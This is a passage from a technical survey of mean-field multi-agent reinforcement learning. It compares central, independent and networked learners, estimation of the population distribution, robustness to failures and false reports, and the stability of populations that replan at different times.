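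The theoretical value for Blue is therefore −1/3, not counting the starting position, and MF-MAPPO reached −0.331. The teams took three or four steps, instead of two, to spread out evenly. Training took 2 hours and 17 minutes. DDPG-MFTG trained for almost 61 hours and ended at 3.774, far from the equilibrium value.

A correct value alone does not prove that the policies are close to equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, two teams that both always play rock reach the correct value of zero, yet either could win every round by switching to paper. The simulated distributions are better evidence, because both teams approached the even split.

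The policies trained with 1,000 agents per team also worked for other team sizes, and the distributions fluctuated less as the teams grew.

In a second test, 100 Blue agents tried to reach a target on a four-by-four grid while 100 Red agents defended it. An agent could be put out of action if the other team outnumbered its own in the same cell. Attackers trained with MF-MAPPO earned up to ten times the reward of those trained with DDPG-MFTG, while the two methods performed similarly in defence. On an eight-by-eight grid with two targets, the teams learned to split up and change direction in response to each other, but this test had no other method for comparison. Jeloka and colleagues report rewards for these battles but not exploitability, so a team trained specifically against the learned policies might still beat them easily.

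## Learning without a central coordinator

Most of the algorithms so far rely on a central learner that knows or simulates the population distribution and gives every agent its policy. This is convenient in a simulator but risky in a deployed system. If one server coordinates all the self-driving cars in a city, for example, its failure affects every car. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games and Control* (Benjamin, 2025) compares this arrangement with two others in which the agents train themselves.

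| | Central | Independent | Networked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns | One agent, from its own experience | Every agent | Every agent |
| What agents transmit | The learner's policy, to everyone | Nothing | Policies and their scores, to neighbours |
| Upper bound on the error in games with small tables | Lowest | Highest | In between |
| Main weakness | Learning stops if the learner fails | Policies drift apart | A bad policy with a high score can spread |

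The central learner here learns from the experience of one arbitrary agent, rather than pooling the whole population's experience, and sends the result to all the others. It is therefore a weaker baseline than its name suggests.

### Learning from one continuing run

A deployed population usually cannot restart whenever the algorithm needs fresh data, so the agents have to learn from a single uninterrupted run in which the distribution changes only through their own actions.

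In 2023, Batuhan Yardim, Semih Cayci, Matthieu Geist and Niao He proved that independent agents can learn an equilibrium this way. In each round, an agent keeps its policy π fixed for a while and estimates its Q-values from the rewards it receives. It waits several steps between updates, because successive observations in one run are correlated. Then it improves its policy by policy mirror ascent, choosing for each state s the action probabilities u that maximise

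Σ over a of u(a) q(s, a) + h(u) − ‖u − π(s)‖² / (2η)

The first term favours actions with high estimated values q, h(u) rewards randomness, and the last term keeps the new policy close to the old one. Suppose an agent chooses evenly between two actions with values 1 and 0. With η = 0.1 and no reward for randomness, the new probabilities are 55% and 45%, whereas a best response would change them to 100% and 0%.

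If each exact update shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a factor L < 1, then after log(8/ε) / log(1/L) rounds every agent's policy is, on average, within

ε + order 1/√N

of the equilibrium policy. For L = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this takes 64 rounds. The number of value updates per round must grow at least as fast as 1/ε², and for independent learners the exponent can be larger. The theorem also assumes that the equilibrium is unique, which usually requires regularisation, that agents keep trying every action, and that they can reach every state from every other.

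### How communication reduces drift

Independent agents have different experiences, so their policies drift apart. This makes learning harder because each agent must evaluate its policy as if everyone used it, but can only observe a population in which others use different policies. The resulting bias in its Q-values grows with the average distance between the agents' policies and with the agent's own distance from the common policy.

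Copying policies from neighbours reduces this bias even if agents ignore how good the policies are, because two agents may then end up with the same one. Benjamin estimates the benefit for a fixed, connected network in which agents always adopt the policy with the highest score. Let d be the network's diameter, the largest number of links that a message needs to get from one agent to another. After C rounds of communication, the part of the error bound that comes from drift is multiplied by about

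(1 − 1/d)^C if C < d, and 0 if C ≥ d

With a diameter of 10, five rounds leave 59% of it and ten rounds leave none. The formula is approximate and compares upper bounds, so actual errors in a particular game may rank differently.

### Making the algorithm practical

The theorem's learning rates are far too small for practical use. They depend on the lowest probability of taking any action and the lowest probability of reaching any state. On an 8 by 8 grid with five actions, these are at most 1/5 and 1/64. At γ = 0.9, the learning rate can then be at most 3.4 × 10⁻⁸.

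Benjamin used a rate of 0.1, about three million times higher than the theorem requires, and far fewer updates than it requires. With these settings, none of the three architectures noticeably improved in 400 rounds.

A replay buffer solved this problem for the central and networked learners, but the independent agents still hardly improved in most tests. Each agent stores the 500 transitions it collects in a round and goes through them 100 times in random order. The theorem does not cover the buffer, because its proof assumes that agents use each observation once and then discard it.

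### Estimating, scoring and sharing

Benjamin and Abate (2024), in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, replace the tables with neural networks, so that policies can handle larger state spaces and respond to the mean field. Their method has four steps:

1. **Estimate the mean field.** Each agent counts the agents in the states it can see and exchanges counts with its neighbours. It assumes that the remaining agents are spread evenly over the states for which it has no count.
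2. **Learn.** Each agent acts, stores its transitions and trains its own Q-network with a neural version of mirror descent.
3. **Score the new policy.** Each agent follows its new policy for a fixed number of steps and adds up the discounted rewards.
4. **Share.** Each agent broadcasts its policy and score. It then adopts one of the policies it has received, or keeps its own, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ).

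An agent choosing between two policies that score 5 and 4 picks the better one 73% of the time at temperature τ = 1 and almost always at τ = 0.1.

To illustrate the first step, suppose 500 agents occupy a grid of 100 cells. One agent and its neighbours have counted 350 agents in 50 cells. The agent therefore assigns the other 150 to the remaining 50 cells, three to each. This method requires knowing the size of the population, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the unseen agents have gathered in one place. Benjamin suggests replacing the even spread with a forecast based on the previous estimate, but has not tested this.

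Benjamin and Abate tested the estimates with 500 agents on a 10 by 10 grid. In one game the agents had to push an object to the edge, and in the other they had to avoid a shark while staying together. Agents that estimated the mean field earned almost as much reward as agents that observed it, except for a small loss in the pushing game when they could communicate only over short distances.

Benjamin and Abate also prove that networked agents improve faster on average than a central learner under two strong assumptions. The scores must rank policies by how well they would do if everyone used them, and all agents must end each round with the same policy. The network is faster because it tends to select a better update than the average-quality one that the central learner sends out.

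If the quality of 500 updates follows a normal distribution, the best is about three standard deviations above the average. But if errors in the scores vary as much as true quality does, the update with the highest score is only about 2.1 standard deviations above the average in true quality. Always choosing the highest score can therefore spread a policy that scored well by luck. In later tests on cooperative populations, this generally lowered returns and made them more variable.

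A server that received all 500 policies and scores could make the same selection. The theorem therefore shows the value of comparing many updates, which does not require a network.

### Results for games and cooperative control

*Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (Benjamin and Abate, 2025) adapts the method to populations with a common goal. Agents also exchange their latest rewards with neighbours to estimate the population's average reward, and they train their Q-networks on this estimate. They still score policies by their individual rewards, because the average would not show which agent's policy was better.

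The table compares average returns in the main tests, in which agents always communicated once per round. Agents could communicate with others within the communication radius, which ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 times the length of the grid's diagonal.

| Test | Agents | Grid | Networked against independent | Networked against central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game: gather anywhere, with tables | 250 | 8 × 8 | Much better | Similar, except at radius 0.2 |
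| Games: gather anywhere or at one of several targets, with neural networks | 500 | 100 × 100 | Better | Better |
| Control: the same two tasks | 500 | 20 × 20 | Better | Worse at radii of 0.2 to 0.6, similar or better at larger ones |
| Control: four tasks that reward spreading out | 500 | 20 × 20 | Better | Better at all radii |

Communication did not help in every setting. In the tabular game where agents had to agree on one of four corners, only agents with communication radii of 0.8 and 1.0 beat independent learners on a 16 by 16 grid. On the smaller grid, the advantage disappeared when τ stayed at 100 instead of starting lower and rising during training.

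Exploitability is a poor guide to learning in games that reward agents for gathering. If everyone wanders at random, no single agent can gain much by changing its behaviour, because there is no crowd to join. Independent agents sometimes had low exploitability for this reason, although they had learned almost nothing. Average returns reveal the lack of learning, but they do not measure how close a population is to equilibrium.

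In the cooperative tasks that reward spreading out, agents with small radii often did best. Wide sharing leads more agents to adopt the same policy, which reduces the diversity these tasks reward.

Most of the improvement came from sharing policies. Giving agents the true mean field or the true average reward did not raise the networked populations' returns, and policies that ignored the mean field did about as well as those that used it. Results on these tasks therefore give little evidence of how well the estimates would work where good decisions depend on them.

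The scoring rule can also undermine the common goal. At the best split in the two-road example, a policy of always taking the shortcut scores better than one of always taking the ring road. Drivers who compare these scores copy the shortcut policy, which pushes the population towards the selfish equilibrium even though the learning step is designed to improve the average.

Benjamin and Abate exclude such cases from their theorem that networked agents outperform independent ones in tasks that reward spreading out. The theorem assumes that any gain in a policy's own quality outweighs the loss of diversity when other agents copy it. They call this assumption strong, and the success of small radii shows that it does not always hold.

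### Failures and new arrivals

Networked populations were robust to several kinds of disruption. In one test with 250 agents, Benjamin gave each policy update a 0.5 probability of failing. When the central learner's update failed, no agent improved in that round. In a network, agents whose updates succeeded could pass them on to others. The networked population learned faster than the central one in the gathering game, and for long periods in the four-corner game.

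In another test, 200 untrained agents joined a population of 50 that had already been learning. In networked populations, the newcomers quickly copied the existing policies from their neighbours. In the four-corner game, these populations recovered quickly, and the one with the largest radius showed no disruption. The central population returned to equilibrium slowly, and the new arrivals set independent learners back considerably.

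In their cooperative tasks, Benjamin and Abate made 90% of communication links fail, including those from the central learner. The networked populations lost little performance. In a task about forming a ring, some did better than before, probably because their policies stayed more diverse, but performance fell with a radius of 0.2.

### Do agents have a reason to share honestly?

In these tests, agents fail to update or messages get lost, but no agent lies. The method depends on honesty because each agent reports its own score, and an agent that adopts another's policy also adopts the score reported for it.

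In the cooperative experiments, rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and agents score a policy over 20 steps, so no true score can exceed 8.8. Suppose an agent compares nine policies with true scores of 5 and one bad policy with a false score of 8.8. At τ = 1, the highest temperature in those experiments, it adopts the bad policy with probability 0.83, and at lower temperatures it is even more likely to do so. If it adopts the bad policy, it also passes on the false score.

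Selfish agents may also prefer to keep a good policy to themselves. Benjamin replies that central methods face the same objection, since a selfish agent has no more reason to obey a central learner than to copy a neighbour. This is a fair criticism of central methods, but it does not give agents a reason to share their policies.

Agents in gathering games have a reason to share their policies, because each agent benefits when others adopt its policy. An agent that knows where to meet gains when others learn it too. This reason does not apply to games in which agents benefit from avoiding each other, so Benjamin and Abate also tested a game that rewards agents for staying in sparsely populated places. Agents that shared policies in that game earned more on average than agents that learned alone.

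That comparison shows that a population can benefit if everyone shares, but not that one agent benefits from sharing when the others already do. An agent that has found an empty area may do best by listening to others and staying silent. To test this, researchers would have to let one agent withhold or falsify its messages and measure what it gains.

The objection matters less when a company owns the fleet and can program every vehicle to report truthfully. But a faulty sensor could still produce a false score, and an attacker could send one. Benjamin does not establish how many false reports it would take to disrupt learning.

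### Training within a neighbourhood

Agents can also avoid a central learner by training only on local information. Haotian Gu, Xin Guo, Xiaoli Wei and Renyuan Xu developed such a method for cooperative agents in *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Decentralized Network Approach* (2021). Their network links states instead of agents. For example, the states could be the districts of a city, where drivers move between neighbouring districts and are affected only by nearby traffic.

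The agents in a district form a team, whose Q-function would normally depend on the whole city. Gu and colleagues prove that the influence of distant districts on this function decays exponentially with distance, so a team can learn using only information from its neighbourhood, with only a small error. Once trained, each agent needs only its own state to choose an action.

Discounting explains why the error falls. If influence crosses at most one link per step, districts more than k links away cannot affect a team's rewards during the next k steps. Later rewards account for a fraction γ^k of the total weight, which is 12% for γ = 0.9 and k = 20. A patient team therefore needs a large neighbourhood, which on a small network may include every district. The method also offers little benefit if everyone responds to a citywide average, because distant districts then affect each team immediately.

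### Agents that learn different policies

Sharing policies works best when agents are alike. A policy that suits a motorcycle may be useless to a lorry, and a high score for one is weak evidence of how well the same policy would work for the other.

In *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (2022), Sriram Ganapathi Subramanian, Matthew Taylor, Mark Crowley and Pascal Poupart drop the assumption of identical agents. Each agent learns its own policy from its local observations and forms its own estimate of the mean field, here the average action of other agents. Using an estimate also avoids a circularity in mean-action methods, where agents need to know the current average action before they act, but that average depends on their actions.

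A Q-learning version provably has a fixed point under suitable conditions. Q-learning and actor-critic versions performed better than common baselines in competitive games and on a ride-sharing problem with real data. The drawback of this flexibility is that agents cannot simply copy a good policy from a neighbour, so each has to learn from its own experience.

### Populations that replan at different times

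Without a coordinator, populations may also change their plans at different times, which can determine whether they reach an equilibrium. Suppose ticket inspectors want to be where fare dodgers are, while fare dodgers want to avoid inspectors. Let x and y be the amounts by which the shares of inspectors and fare dodgers in the north of a city exceed their equilibrium values. The inspectors' target is x = py and the fare dodgers' target is y = −qx, where p and q measure how strongly each population responds to the other.

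When a population replans, it moves a fraction s of the way to its target. Small deviations from equilibrium die out if

- s < 2 / (1 + pq), when both replan at the same time
- s < 2 / (1 + √(pq)), when they take turns and each sees the other's latest move

With p = q = 2, the limits are 0.40 and 0.67. At s = 0.5, deviations grow by about 12% per round if both populations replan at the same time, but halve in each full cycle if they take turns.

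Taking turns does not help if each population replans many times before the other reacts. Ten consecutive moves, each covering 20% of the remaining distance, take a population 89% of the way to its target. This exceeds the 67% limit, so the deviations grow even though each move is small.

Both limits depend on the product pq, so to choose a safe step size, each population needs at least an upper bound on how strongly the other reacts. Unless pq is below 1, it also needs to know how often the other replans. When pq is below 1, the deviations die out for any s up to 1 and any order of moves, provided that both populations keep replanning and see each other's latest positions.
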